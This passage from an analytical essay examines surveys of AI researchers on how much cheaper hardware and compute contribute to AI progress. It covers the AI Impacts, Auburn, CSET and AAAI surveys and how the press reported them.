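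The examples in the 2016 questions may also have influenced the answers. In the hardware question, AI Impacts told respondents to write 75 if they thought progress was proportional to the computation a dollar buys, or 20 if they thought only 20% of progress would have been lost. The question about researchers used 50 and 20, and the other three used only 20. Only the hardware question had an example above 50, and some respondents may have used that number as a starting point. But the example can't have been decisive, because the median for algorithms was also 50%, even though that question had no example above 20.

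### The 2023 answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the journal article, shows the 2023 survey's answers in a chart but doesn't give the medians. Hardware again had the largest estimated effect. Researcher effort and algorithms had the smallest, though algorithms had tied for first place in 2016 and for second in 2022. All five inputs seemed to matter substantially.

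The answers varied widely for every input. Grace and colleagues also found many more answers of exactly 0% and exactly 100% than they had expected. An answer of 100% means that AI would have made no progress in the period if, for instance, there had been half as many researchers or chips had become only five times cheaper. Very few AI researchers can believe that. The survey team suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the question. These respondents may, for example, have given the share of progress that would remain instead of the share that would be lost, in which case an answer of 100% would mean that nothing changed.

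In the preprint, the team took the fairly even results across the five inputs as evidence against a "common narrative" that cheaper computing drives AI progress more than anything else does. That seems right as a description of the respondents' views. Hardware came first, but its lead over the other inputs should have been much bigger if researchers generally believed that cheap computing had driven nearly all progress.

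There are two reasons not to rely on this result too heavily. Misunderstandings would make the inputs look more alike. If a fifth of the respondents misread the questions and answered roughly at random, their answers would pull the average for every input towards the same middle value, and hardware's real lead would look smaller. Similar averages can also hide strong individual views. If half of the respondents thought hardware was dominant and the other half thought algorithms were, the two inputs would look equally important, though nobody believed that they were. The journal version repeats the result, the wide spread and the suspicion about misunderstandings, but leaves out the sentence about the common narrative.

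The question also specifies the price of computing but not how laboratories would have reacted to it. Suppose a laboratory actually spent $1 million on computing at the end of the decade. If chips had been four times as expensive, the same budget would have bought a quarter as much computing. Doubling the budget would have bought half the original amount, and quadrupling it would have bought the full amount. A respondent who is convinced that AI progress depends entirely on computing power could therefore give a low answer if they expect that companies would have paid the higher price, or a very high one if they assume that budgets would have stayed fixed.

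The hardware question in the later surveys is also ambiguous, because the published wording for 2022 and 2023 has "over the last n years" where the 2016 wording has ten years. The 2022 hardware answers therefore do not refer to a definite period. The other four questions still refer to the past decade, and at the rate Barnett cites, a 20-fold fall in the price of computing for AI would take between eleven and twelve years, so a decade is a reasonable guess at n.

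### What 50% or 60% less progress could mean

Respondents who measure progress differently can give very different answers even if they hold the same belief about hardware, such as that cheaper hardware was responsible for all of AI's progress over the decade.

The first measures progress on a logarithmic scale, so each halving in the price of computing brings an equal step forward. She therefore counts 4.3 steps in the real decade and 2.3 in the imagined one. The exact calculation is 1 − log 5 ÷ log 20 ≈ 0.46, so she answers 46%.

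The second measures progress in proportion to the computation that a dollar buys. By the end of the real decade a dollar bought 20 times as much as at the start, and by the end of the imagined one it buys only 5 times as much. He calculates 1 − 5 ÷ 20 and answers 75%, which is the example AI Impacts printed. (Strictly, the gain over the starting level is 19 in the real decade and 4 in the imagined one, which would make the loss 79%.)

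So two people who agree completely about hardware give answers almost 30 points apart. This difference is larger than the gap between hardware and any other input except researcher effort in 2022.

It also makes the medians hard to interpret. On the proportional measure, an answer of 50% is two-thirds of the maximum, so it comes from someone who thinks that hardware was very important but that other things mattered too. On the logarithmic measure, someone who gives hardware all the credit would answer slightly less than 50%, and 60% is well above that. Respondents could have good reasons for going that high, for example if they think that some methods only work above a certain amount of computing power. But I suspect it is more likely that respondents used a mixture of measures and that many simply picked a round number that felt about right, since AI Impacts had asked for approximate answers.

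### Is hardware's lead real?

The hardware question describes a more drastic change than the others. By the end of the imagined decade, hardware costs four times as much as it actually did, while the other questions only halve an input. Hardware might rank above the other inputs simply because respondents had to imagine losing more of it.

The following rough calculation only illustrates how much this could matter, because nobody asked the respondents what would happen if the price of hardware merely doubled. It assumes that progress follows a power law, which here means that every halving of an input reduces progress by the same proportion. If the price is four times as high, a fixed budget buys a quarter as much hardware, which is two halvings.

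- An answer of 50% means that half of the progress remains after two halvings. Each halving must then leave about 71% of it, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. A single halving would cost about 29% of progress.
- An answer of 60% means that 40% of the progress remains after two halvings. Each must leave about 63%, since 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.4. A single halving would cost about 37%.

On this assumption, hardware loses most of its lead. Its 2016 median falls from 50% to 29%, about the same as researcher effort and lower than everything else. Its 2022 median falls from 60% to 37%, which is below algorithms and data, just above funding, and still clearly above researcher effort.

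The funding answers offer a rough check on this. Halving all funding would leave laboratories less money for both chips and people, so it should reduce progress at least as much as halving the chips alone. Respondents thought that halving funding would reduce progress by 40% in the 2016 survey and 35% in the 2022 survey. The converted hardware figures of 29% and 37% are roughly compatible with those answers. The original figures of 50% and 60% fit the funding answers only if losing three-quarters of the hardware is much worse than losing half of all funding, as the conversion assumes.

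This correction is probably too strong, however. In the imagined decade, hardware starts at its real price, and the gap grows gradually until hardware costs four times as much as it really did, whereas in the other questions the researchers or the funding are missing throughout. If prices fall steadily and laboratories spend the same amount each year, they get about 39% as much computation over the decade as they really had, rather than 25%. Repeating the calculation with 39% changes the answers of 50% and 60% to about 40% and 49%. Hardware would then be level with data and funding in 2016, and with data and algorithms in 2022.

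Algorithms also need separate treatment, because "half as much progress in AI algorithms" describes a slower rate of improvement, as the hardware question does, while researchers and dollars are amounts that can be cut in half. If people think of algorithms as becoming a certain number of times more efficient each decade, then half as much progress means going half as far on a logarithmic scale, which is almost exactly what AI Impacts asked them to imagine for hardware. In that case it is fairer to compare the two answers without adjusting them, and hardware and algorithms tie in 2016, while hardware leads by ten points in 2022.

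On a cautious reading, the results suggest that researchers consider cheaper hardware one of the most important causes of recent progress, and that in 2022 they considered it clearly more important than the number of researchers. Whether they consider it more important than data or algorithms depends on assumptions that the survey did not test. AI Impacts could reduce this problem quite easily by asking some respondents to imagine that hardware had cost twice as much throughout the decade.

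### From lost progress to later dates

Taken at face value, the 2022 median implies that slower price falls would have reduced the rate of AI progress by 60%. The field would then be moving at 40% of its real speed, and if it stayed that slow, ten years' worth of progress would take 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25 years. The same arithmetic would push the 2022 forecast for HLMI from 2060 to the 2110s, a delay of at least 50 years.

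The survey doesn't support this step. Respondents estimated how much progress would have been missing over a past period, but not how long the slowdown would last, and the result depends heavily on its length. If prices fell steadily in the real decade, hardware was five times cheaper after about 5.4 years. A field that depended only on hardware prices would therefore end the imagined decade where the real field had been after 5.4 years, or 4.6 years behind. If prices then fell at their normal speed again, HLMI would still come 4.6 years late. A fifteen-year delay over the next ten years' worth of progress would require hardware prices to keep falling slowly the whole time.

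This example also shows that 60% less progress over a decade need not put the field six years behind. The imagined field lacks whatever the real one achieved in its last 4.6 years. If more than half of the decade's progress came in those years, losing them could well mean losing 60% of it. Respondents tended to think that progress had sped up. In 2022, 56% said their own area had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it, and 18% said the first half. In 2023, the figures were 60% and 17%.

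AI Impacts told respondents to think of progress as they naturally would, and did not define it as progress toward HLMI. A researcher who studies image recognition may naturally think of error rates on images. Losing 60% of the improvement in those error rates could delay HLMI by many years if HLMI requires better image recognition, or not at all if the missing piece is an idea that nobody has had yet.

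AI Impacts does try to turn past progress into dates elsewhere in the surveys. It adapts Robin Hanson's question about how far each subfield has come in 20 years, asking instead about the time the respondent has worked in it. In 2023, a straight-line projection from the answers gave a median of 19 years until a respondent's area reached human level, compared with 24 years for HLMI when AI Impacts asked directly. Grace and colleagues treat the projection as very rough, partly because no particular share of areas has to reach human level before machines can do every task. Combining it with the hardware answers would add more guesswork, because many of the people who answered one question never saw the other.

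Respondents were also asked only about hardware becoming cheaper more slowly, not about it becoming cheaper faster. A respondent could think that AI would have lost half of its progress with more expensive chips, because researchers would have been short of computing power, but gained almost nothing from cheaper ones, because researchers might have had more computing power than they knew how to use. A question about faster price declines would be more relevant to whether more computing power would bring human-level AI sooner.

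AI Impacts publishes the anonymous responses from its 2022 and 2023 surveys, so anyone can check whether, among people who happened to receive both questions, those who thought hardware very important also expected HLMI earlier. Such a correlation would not prove that cheaper hardware brings the date forward. The medians alone show no sign of a correlation. Between 2016 and 2022, the median for hardware rose by ten points, while the median HLMI date moved by only one year.

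### Intelligence explosion questions without hardware

AI Impacts also asked three questions about what would happen after HLMI. These questions are the part of the surveys closest to the idea of a Singularity. In 2023, each participant in this part received one of the three.

In all three surveys, respondents rated how likely this argument is to be broadly correct: once AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median answer was "about even chance" (41–60%) each time. Of the 299 people who answered in 2023, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

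In another question, respondents assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance that it will dramatically increase the rate of technological improvement worldwide, for example by a factor of ten. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years. In the last question, respondents estimate the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median within two years was 10% in all three surveys, and the median within thirty years was 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022 and 2023.

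None of the three questions mentions hardware, although one of the main disagreements among people who study intelligence explosions is whether AI systems could improve themselves quickly with existing chips or would have to wait for more. A respondent who put the feedback argument at 30% might have expected experiments to run short of computing power, or good ideas to get harder to find, and the answer would not show which. Sandberg and Shulman's hardware overhang, in which people already own far more computing power than the first human-level AI needs, would be a reason to give a high figure for the first two years, but respondents were not asked whether they expected one.

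Cheaper computing can still affect the last question through its definition. AI Impacts defines "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". In the 2016 survey, it told respondents that the price of hardware had fallen 20-fold over the previous decade. If the first HLMI cost about as much as human workers and hardware prices then fell that much again in a decade, the same machine might count as vastly better than people without becoming more intelligent. Some respondents may have given the thirty-year period a high chance for that reason, while others may have been imagining machines far more intelligent than any person.

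## Surveys of researchers about their own need for computing power

AI Impacts asked researchers to imagine a different past for the whole field, while two other surveys asked about matters closer to their daily work. In 2018, a team at Auburn University asked conference attendees how much faster AI would progress if every researcher had unlimited compute, and just over half expected it to go at least twice as fast. In 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, asked American researchers what had held back their own projects. They blamed shortages of people and data more often than shortages of compute. Both results can be right, although they appear to conflict.

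### Unlimited compute for everyone

For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), the Auburn team approached randomly chosen attendees at three conferences. ICML and IJCAI, both large general conferences, took place back to back in Stockholm. HLAI, in Prague, was a joint conference on human-level AI that included that year's meeting in the AGI series, which had hosted the AGI-09 survey. The team collected 406 email addresses, and 164 people completed the questionnaire, 119 from Stockholm and 45 from Prague. The 40% response rate was far higher than the 15% to 17% for AI Impacts' emails, probably because these people had already agreed in person to take part.

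Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do a given percentage of "human tasks" at least as well as a typical person. The questionnaire defined human tasks as all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do, and it avoided terms such as AGI. For the higher percentages, respondents gave separate dates for many specialised systems working side by side and for a single broadly capable system.

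| What AI could do | Years until a 10% chance | Years until a 50% chance | Years until a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, specialised systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% of tasks, specialised systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% of tasks, one broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% of tasks, specialised systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| **99% of tasks, one broad system** | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The table shows median answers, in years from 2018. The last row is the closest to human-level AI, and the median answer gives it a 50% chance by 2068. Fifteen of the 164 respondents gave answers that the team interpreted as "never" for at least one row. Respondents from Prague expected everything in the table sooner than those from Stockholm. After adjusting for job, region and gender, their predicted wait for the last row was less than half as long. The journal version, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement*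 (2020), has the same 50-year median for 99% of tasks, but its abstract gives 15 years for a 10% chance, while the 2019 table gives 25 or 30.

The survey ended with questions about compute. Respondents saw a chart from the AI company OpenAI, which reported that the compute used to train milestone AI systems had doubled every three and a half months for six years. They estimated the chance that this trend would continue for another five years and for another ten. Then they rated on a scale how much AI progress would speed up if all researchers had unlimited computational resources.

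Gruetzemacher and colleagues paraphrase this last question and show the distribution of answers only in a chart. The one figure in their text is that 51.2% of participants (84 of 164) expected an increase of 100% or more, meaning progress at least twice as fast. With a sample this size, the true share among conference attendees could easily be eight points higher or lower, so it isn't certain that most of them would agree. CSET's later paper reports the same result as a majority predicting an increase of 50% or more. This is correct but understates the finding, and a reader could easily think the typical answer was about 50%.

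If doubling the speed of progress halved the wait, the median respondent's 50 years would become 25, and 2068 would become 2043. Nobody in the survey gave that date, and inferring dates from the speed of progress is as unreliable here as it was with the AI Impacts answers. Unlimited compute might lead to only a few years of experiments before researchers ran out of ideas worth testing.

The answers also depend on how much growth in compute respondents already expected. As a group, they gave the trend in OpenAI's chart a better than 75% chance of continuing for ten years. At that rate, compute doubles every three and a half months and grows about 20 billion times in a decade. Someone who really expected that would have to think that AI progress would still be at half its possible speed with 20 billion times more compute.

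More likely, few respondents calculated what continuing the trend would cost. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that cost $1 million in 2018 would, on this trend, cost about $650 trillion in 2028, several times the world's annual output. Micah Musser, lead author on CSET's 2023 report on its survey, described a similar projection in a CSET talk that year. He and a co-author had extended the trend and found that training a single model would cost as much as the gross domestic product of the United States as early as 2026.

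This makes the unlimited-compute answers harder to trust as well. Respondents gave them on the same page, just after seeing a chart that tied AI's best-known successes to rapidly growing amounts of compute. The chart may well have pushed the answers up, which would be a framing effect. The survey also included no matching question about unlimited data or unlimited numbers of good researchers, and respondents might have expected even more from those.

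Even with the chart in front of them, nearly half of the respondents expected unlimited compute to less than double progress. They must have thought that something else would soon limit progress.

### Whom CSET asked

CSET ran one survey, mainly in June and July 2022, and described it in two publications that give different numbers of respondents. CSET's 2023 report, *The Main Resource is the Human*, mentions more than 400 researchers, while *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) mentions more than 500. The survey produced 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, so the smaller number matches the complete responses and the larger one matches the total of 533. CSET left another 47 responses, which came in through the team's own contacts, out of both publications. According to its online materials for the survey, including them does not change the core results.

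CSET took most of its mailing list from a database of publications, where it found 27,172 people who had published in any of 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021 while working at an American institution. Most of these people were academics, so CSET added 3,894 people in industry from LinkedIn who either had a job title such as "machine learning engineer" or did technical work at one of 46 AI start-ups. A screening question removed anyone who did not work on AI at least some of the time. Of those who finished the survey, 67% worked in academia, 29% in industry and 3% in government.

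If all of these people received an invitation, fewer than 2% responded. Musser said in his talk that many of the addresses were probably dead and that the number of responses matters much more than the rate. Dead addresses do make the rate look worse than it was, but a large number of responses reduces only random error, not participation bias. A survey about compute might attract people who are short of it, or people who are tired of hearing about it.

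Musser also pointed to the even spread of respondents across higher- and lower-ranked universities. But the paper's figures for this cover the email domains of everyone who received an invitation, started the survey or completed it, so they are better evidence that the mailing list was broad than that the respondents were representative.

### What held projects back

Gelles and colleagues first asked respondents to think of the project from the past five years that had made the most significant contribution to their field, and to rate how important various things had been to its success. "Specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" were very or extremely important for 90%, large amounts of compute for 52% and unique data for 51%. Respondents rated each item separately, so rating one highly didn't require rating another lower. The 90% figure is not very informative, because few people would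 say their best work took no particular skill.

When researchers were asked what they would do first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled, 52% said they would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. The question is useful because it makes respondents choose between compute and other needs, but it may still understate the need for compute. Among academics, 82% used machines on their own premises, which the university had often already paid for. A researcher who gets compute free but has to pay salaries has good reason to spend extra money on staff, even if they often wait for a machine.

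Respondents also reported how often, over the past two years, they had rejected, revised or abandoned projects for lack of compute, data or available researchers. They had rejected and abandoned projects less often for lack of compute than for either of the other reasons, and 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute. Lack of data was again the most common reason for revising projects, but there was no significant difference between lack of compute and lack of researchers. Most respondents (76%) had revised a project at least "sometimes" because they lacked compute.

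This makes sense because a project can usually make do with less compute. A team that lacks the compute to train a large model can train a smaller one, or run three experiments instead of ten, whereas a team that can't get the hospital records it needs may have no project at all. Much of the harm from a compute shortage may therefore be smaller and less convincing research, which people are less likely to notice than a cancelled project. One respondent complained that reviewers often reject papers for having too few experiments when the cause is a lack of compute.

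The answers about government help also suggest that researchers want more compute than the headline result implies. Respondents could choose any number of five kinds of help, and 325 chose grants, 268 compute, 238 data, 148 technical staff, and 124 guidelines and standards. More chose compute than data, though respondents had blamed a lack of data more often than a lack of compute for stopping their projects. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people prefer flexible help, and that compute, like money, is useful for many kinds of project.

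### Academia and industry

Commentators often say that universities can no longer keep up with industry in AI because they cannot afford the compute. CSET's respondents gave this mixed support. Academics had spent significantly less on compute for their most demanding project than people in industry had. But measured in GPU-hours, there was no significant difference. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI training, and a GPU-hour is one such chip working for an hour.)

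The amount of computation in a GPU-hour depends on the chip. An old chip may do far less in an hour than a new one, and Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have been using cheaper, slower chips. They still prefer GPU-hours to dollars, partly because more people could report them (332 against 261) and partly because academics get discounts and may count machines their university already owns as costing nothing. These are good reasons to distrust the dollar figures, but they don't establish that academics and industry researchers had equal computing power.

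Academics were more likely to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it over the past two years. But they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would stop them from contributing to AI in the next decade. *The AI innovation race*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that 35% of the academics in CSET's survey named better computing resources as a significant factor in a possible move to industry, while 70% named better pay.

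Rebecca Gelles and Ronnie Kinoshita gave a plausible explanation in the AIhub interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024). They think academics without much compute have already learned to work without it, by choosing subfields and projects that need little. One respondent described doing this and said there were "several lifetimes worth of projects" of that kind.

If that is right, CSET's questions can't fully measure how much compute limits research. A researcher who gave up on training large models in 2017 and has studied small ones since would truthfully report that compute almost never stops a project, because they no longer consider the projects it would stop. Questions about talent and data have the same problem to some degree, but with compute, people can look up the price of a thousand chips and rule out a project before they start planning it.

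### The past decade and the next

CSET also asked respondents how strongly they agreed that each of five factors had driven progress in the field as a whole over the past decade, and that each would drive it over the next.

| Factor | Strongly agree for the past decade | Strongly agree for the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| **More compute** | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
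| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Gilbert + Tobin's article reports the correct percentages for compute but misinterprets them. It says that 59% of respondents thought computing power had primarily driven AI progress, and that 40% thought it would be the main driver in future. Respondents rated each of the five factors separately rather than choosing a main driver. They could strongly agree with all five, which is why the first column adds up to 202% and the second to 214%.

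The percentages also leave out respondents who chose "agree" rather than "strongly agree". If a fifth of all respondents moved from "strongly agree" to "agree", the figure for compute would fall from 59% to about 39%, even if nobody thought compute would stop mattering. The table therefore shows that fewer researchers felt strongly about compute when they looked ahead, not that 60% expected it to be unimportant.

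The fall for compute and the rise for algorithms are both statistically significant, and the other three changes are not. Compute went from first place to fourth. (Musser said in his talk that it came last for the next decade, but in the published table the number of researchers ranks below it.) When he gave the talk, Musser thought such a shift was likely because the cost of the largest training runs could not keep growing as it had, so developers would have to find more efficient methods or progress would slow.

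CSET's report also says, in a passage that Gilbert + Tobin quote, that the prediction that algorithms will matter more and compute less "could be a reflection of the researchers' own interests". Researchers tend to find new methods, which need their knowledge and creativity, more interesting and valuable than progress through computing power alone. CSET adds that more compute has often worked better than more ingenuity, a "bitter lesson" that researchers may not have fully accepted.

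The answers fit this warning quite well. Only 31% of respondents strongly agreed that better algorithms drove past progress, a claim that can be checked against the record, but 53% strongly agreed that they would drive future progress, which can't yet be checked. The same bias could affect respondents' answers about their own projects, where 90% rated skill as very or extremely important, since the skill was largely their own. Vanity seems less likely to explain reports of abandoning projects for lack of data, so those answers are probably more reliable.

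The bias may not be the whole explanation. A researcher could reasonably believe that the field was short of compute in 2012, has since bought a lot of it, and would now gain more from better ideas.

### Why unlimited compute can help when people are scarcer

The Auburn team asked what would happen with unlimited computing power, while CSET asked about the next purchase. A hypothetical project shows how different the answers can be. The project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 60 thinking, writing code and interpreting results, and 40 waiting for computers.

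| Change | Days of people's work | Days of waiting | Total | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 100 | 1 |
| Twice the compute | 60 | 20 | 80 | 1.25 times |
| Staff who work twice as fast | 30 | 40 | 70 | 1.43 times |
| Unlimited compute | 60 | 0 | 60 | 1.67 times |

If doubling its staff cost the same as doubling its compute, this team would spend the money on staff, but it would still finish 67% faster with unlimited compute. A member could therefore truthfully tell CSET that talent is the tighter limit and the Auburn team that unlimited compute would help a lot.

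Unlimited compute would speed up the project by 100%, as just over half of the Auburn respondents expected, only if waiting took up at least half of the project. People would then no longer be the tighter limit, unless compute were more expensive to double. So the example explains part of the difference between the surveys, but maybe not all of it. Unlimited compute might also change what people work on. Shane Legg argued that a team that never had to wait could try methods that are now far too wasteful to consider. Progress might then speed up by more than the saved waiting time.

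Economists describe such limits with a formula in which a more negative value of ρ (rho) means that one input can do less to make up for a shortage of another. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay on whether AI could improve itself quickly without more chips, applies the formula to AI research with equal weight on compute and research labour. If compute stays fixed and labour becomes unlimited, the speed of progress can rise to at most 0.5^(1/ρ) times its present level. With ρ = −0.4, a value that Epoch AI has used, the ceiling is about 6 times the present speed. The essay cites economic estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, which give ceilings from about 2 to about 100 times the present speed.

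Because the two weights are equal, the formula gives the same ceilings when compute is unlimited and labour is fixed, as in the Auburn question. A respondent who expected progress to go exactly twice as fast would imply that ρ = −1, near the strict end of the range. This matches the example above of a project that is half work and half waiting. Such a respondent believes that compute is a serious limit now and that people would become the limit soon after compute stopped being one. Higher answers would imply that compute can replace people more easily. The equal weights are an assumption, though, and a field in which people mattered more than compute would have a lower ceiling for the same ρ.

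The surveys also reached different people in different years and asked about different things. The Auburn respondents thought about all researchers, including the few who need enormous amounts of compute, while most of CSET's questions were about the respondent's own project. If unlimited compute made a tenth of researchers many times more productive and barely affected the rest, the field could speed up considerably even though the typical researcher noticed little change.

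### From the typical project to the largest training runs

That uneven effect matters for human-level AI because a small number of companies train the largest models. CSET's sample includes very few projects near their scale. Respondents reported the GPU-hours of their most compute-intensive project in the past five years. So few chose the two highest categories that Gelles and colleagues merged them in their analysis. The merged category starts at 50,000 GPU-hours, about what six chips would use in a year. A company that runs 10,000 chips for three months uses about 21.6 million GPU-hours, more than 400 times that threshold.

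Within the sample, people who used more compute felt more limited by it. They worried more about having enough in future, changed their plans more often for lack of it, and were more likely to make it their first spending priority. They also thought it had contributed more to past progress and expected it to contribute more in the next decade. Academics who used the most compute were the most worried group. If the pattern continues beyond the range that CSET measured, compute should limit frontier developers much more than the typical respondent. It may not continue that far, but the pattern runs counter to the survey's headline result.

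Musser offered two explanations for why researchers use such different amounts of compute. Either everyone would like to do compute-heavy work but most people lack access, or researchers choose kinds of research that benefit from extra compute to different degrees and then stay in them. He thought the worries of the heaviest users supported the second explanation. If that explanation is right, a frontier developer has chosen the kind of research that benefits most from compute, so answers from researchers who chose other kinds are weak evidence about that developer's needs.

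Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that compute presently constrains progress towards more general models, but write that this affects only a small minority of researchers. In a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill, *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, Musser noted that language models made up about three-quarters of the 25 most recent models with known compute in a widely used database of "notable" AI systems, although far fewer than three-quarters of AI researchers work on language modelling. He called those models "important but anomalous".

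The size of the minority is a good reason for a government supporting AI research in general not to spend everything on chips, but it doesn't help predict when human-level AI will arrive. Suppose that 990 out of 1,000 researchers are short of talent or data, and the other 10 are short of compute. If those 10 are the ones building the systems that may reach human level, more compute would make the most difference to the date, but a survey that counts every researcher equally will show that compute hardly matters.

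Tim Hwang, who moderated Musser's talk, raised a version of this objection, asking why policy shouldn't concentrate on language models if they were the most important breakthrough. Musser replied that their strategic value was debatable, and that governments usually fund many kinds of basic research without deciding in advance which will matter most. His answer is fair as a point about research funding, but it doesn't address the question about dates. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* takes the opposite view of policy from CSET and compares compute to oil and steel because it is scarce, concentrated and controllable. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since compute can be plentiful enough for most academic projects and still be scarce for the few companies that want hundreds of thousands of chips.

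Musser's argument about costs can also be read as evidence that compute is a constraint. He expected growth in the largest training runs to slow because nobody could pay for it indefinitely, and CSET's *How Important is Compute to the Future of AI?*, the announcement of his talk, says that this growth was already slowing. He took this as a reason to look beyond compute. But a developer that would train a model ten times larger if it could afford to is limited by compute, and cheaper chips would let it go ahead.

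Still, frontier developers depend on more than their own training runs. About half of the innovations Barnett catalogued could have come from teams with little compute. Researchers like CSET's respondents can produce such innovations, and a shortage of good people among them could delay progress at the frontier too. According to Gilbert + Tobin, even the start-ups in CSET's sample put talent first and credited their success more to data than to compute.

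The answers to CSET's survey also date from a few months before the release of ChatGPT. If many researchers have since started working on large language models, more researchers are probably short of compute now.

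## The 2025 AAAI survey: is scaling enough?

CSET asked researchers what was holding back their own work, whereas the scientific society AAAI asked in its 2025 survey whether scaling up current AI approaches was likely to produce AGI. Of those who answered, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. A respondent could give that answer and still believe that AGI needs far more hardware than anyone has today, though several news outlets took the result to mean that more hardware wouldn't help produce AGI.

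### Who answered

The survey was part of a study led from summer 2024 to spring 2025 by Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher who was AAAI's president at the time. AAAI (2025) published the study as *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Rossi picked 24 experienced researchers to lead the work on 17 topics, and AAAI's staff sent a questionnaire on the same topics to the society's wider community. Of the 475 people who responded, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About 20% were students, and just over half were in North America. The report's introduction gives no response rate, so it is hard to judge how much participation bias affected the results.

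The 76% is probably based on fewer than 475 answers, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% (about 260 people) chose reasoning, and 31% (about 150) chose embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body, such as a robot. The percentages in the chapters on AI agents and ethics allow closer estimates, of about 167 and 160 people. For example, the agents chapter reports 68.86%, which is 115 out of 167.

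If the AGI questions also had about 160 respondents, the 76% represents about 120 researchers, while most press reports imply about 360. Random error would then be about seven percentage points either way, too little to overturn the majority. Self-selection is a bigger concern, and the chapter on embodied AI includes a warning about it in its own results.

### What the majority doubted

AAAI summarises the answers in one sentence, which quotes the phrase "scaling up current AI approaches" and interprets the result as doubt that current machine-learning methods are sufficient for general intelligence. The summary mentions no deadline, so the result doesn't directly show when respondents expect general intelligence. "Unlikely" is also broad enough that the 76% could include both someone who gave scaling a 30% chance and someone who gave it a 1% chance.

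Other answers in the survey suggest what respondents thought was missing. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. When asked how to make AI systems more factual, 73% rated research on new neural-network designs as important, a higher share than for any other option. In the embodied AI group, 75% agreed that having a body is important for the future of AI research.

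These doubts are all about methods, and they don't imply that AGI is impossible. The chapter on embodied AI identifies no intrinsic obstacle so far to building embodied agents with human-level abilities.

### How "not enough" became "dead end"

In *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, an article for the news site Futurism, Landymore called the survey a "resounding rebuff" to the industry's habit of giving its models and data centres more hardware. He added that it was safe to say researchers widely see scaling as a dead end. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* also used the phrase "dead end", but narrowed the question to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The Decoder's headline also narrowed it to LLMs.

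The narrowing matters because AAAI asked about all current approaches. Someone who expected LLMs to fail on their own but succeed when combined with other existing methods would be a sceptic under Live Science's wording and an optimist under AAAI's.

Some of the coverage was more careful. The headline of Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* goes too far, but the article correctly reports the majority view that scaling alone "will not be sufficient". RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) took nearly the opposite message from the same survey.

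People who read the survey result as a "dead end" confuse three claims. More hardware is sufficient for AGI if it would produce AGI without any new ideas. It is necessary if AGI can't happen without it, and helpful if it makes AGI more likely or brings it about sooner. AAAI asked about sufficiency, and more hardware could be insufficient but still both necessary and helpful.

Object recognition shows that hardware can matter even when scaling up current methods is not enough. If AAAI had asked researchers in 1995 whether scaling up their approaches would produce a program that recognises objects in photographs, "unlikely" would have been a good answer. Geoffrey Hinton later listed mistakes of method that faster machines alone would not have corrected, but he also said the machines were far too slow. The network that won the 2012 recognition contest combined better methods with much faster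 hardware, so it would have been wrong to treat the 1995 answer as a reason to ignore hardware.

Researchers with very different views about hardware could all have joined AAAI's majority:

| What a respondent might believe | Is scaling enough? | Would more compute bring AGI sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI needs a new method, and finding it will take many large experiments | Unlikely | Yes |
| Someone will find the new method on a small machine, but running it will take more compute than anyone has | Unlikely | Yes, if the method would otherwise have to wait for hardware |
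| Someone will find the new method on a small machine, and it will run on existing hardware | Unlikely | No |
| The rush to scale is taking people and money away from the search for the new method | Unlikely | No, and buying it could even delay AGI |

"Dead end" would be a fair summary if most of the 76% held one of the last two views. The fourth view is close to a complaint from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and member of AAAI's panel. In remarks to New Scientist that Landymore quotes, he said the vast investments in scaling had always seemed misplaced to him because there was no comparable effort to understand the systems. The survey doesn't show how many respondents agreed with him.

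### What developers have said and spent

The best-known statements from the heads of large AI companies mostly don't claim that scaling is enough. Fortune (2025) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote in February 2025 that systems "that start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has said that AGI "could come as early as 2026". Neither mentions compute in the sentence quoted. Amodei also gave 2026 as an early possibility, so he won't be wrong merely because the year ends without AGI.

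According to Landymore, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in December 2024 that the easy gains in AI were over but that there was no reason the industry couldn't "just keep scaling up". He was claiming that scaling still helps. In *Beyond big models*, Brodsky attributes to Altman and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the stronger claim that relentless scaling could put AGI within reach, but the wording is Brodsky's.

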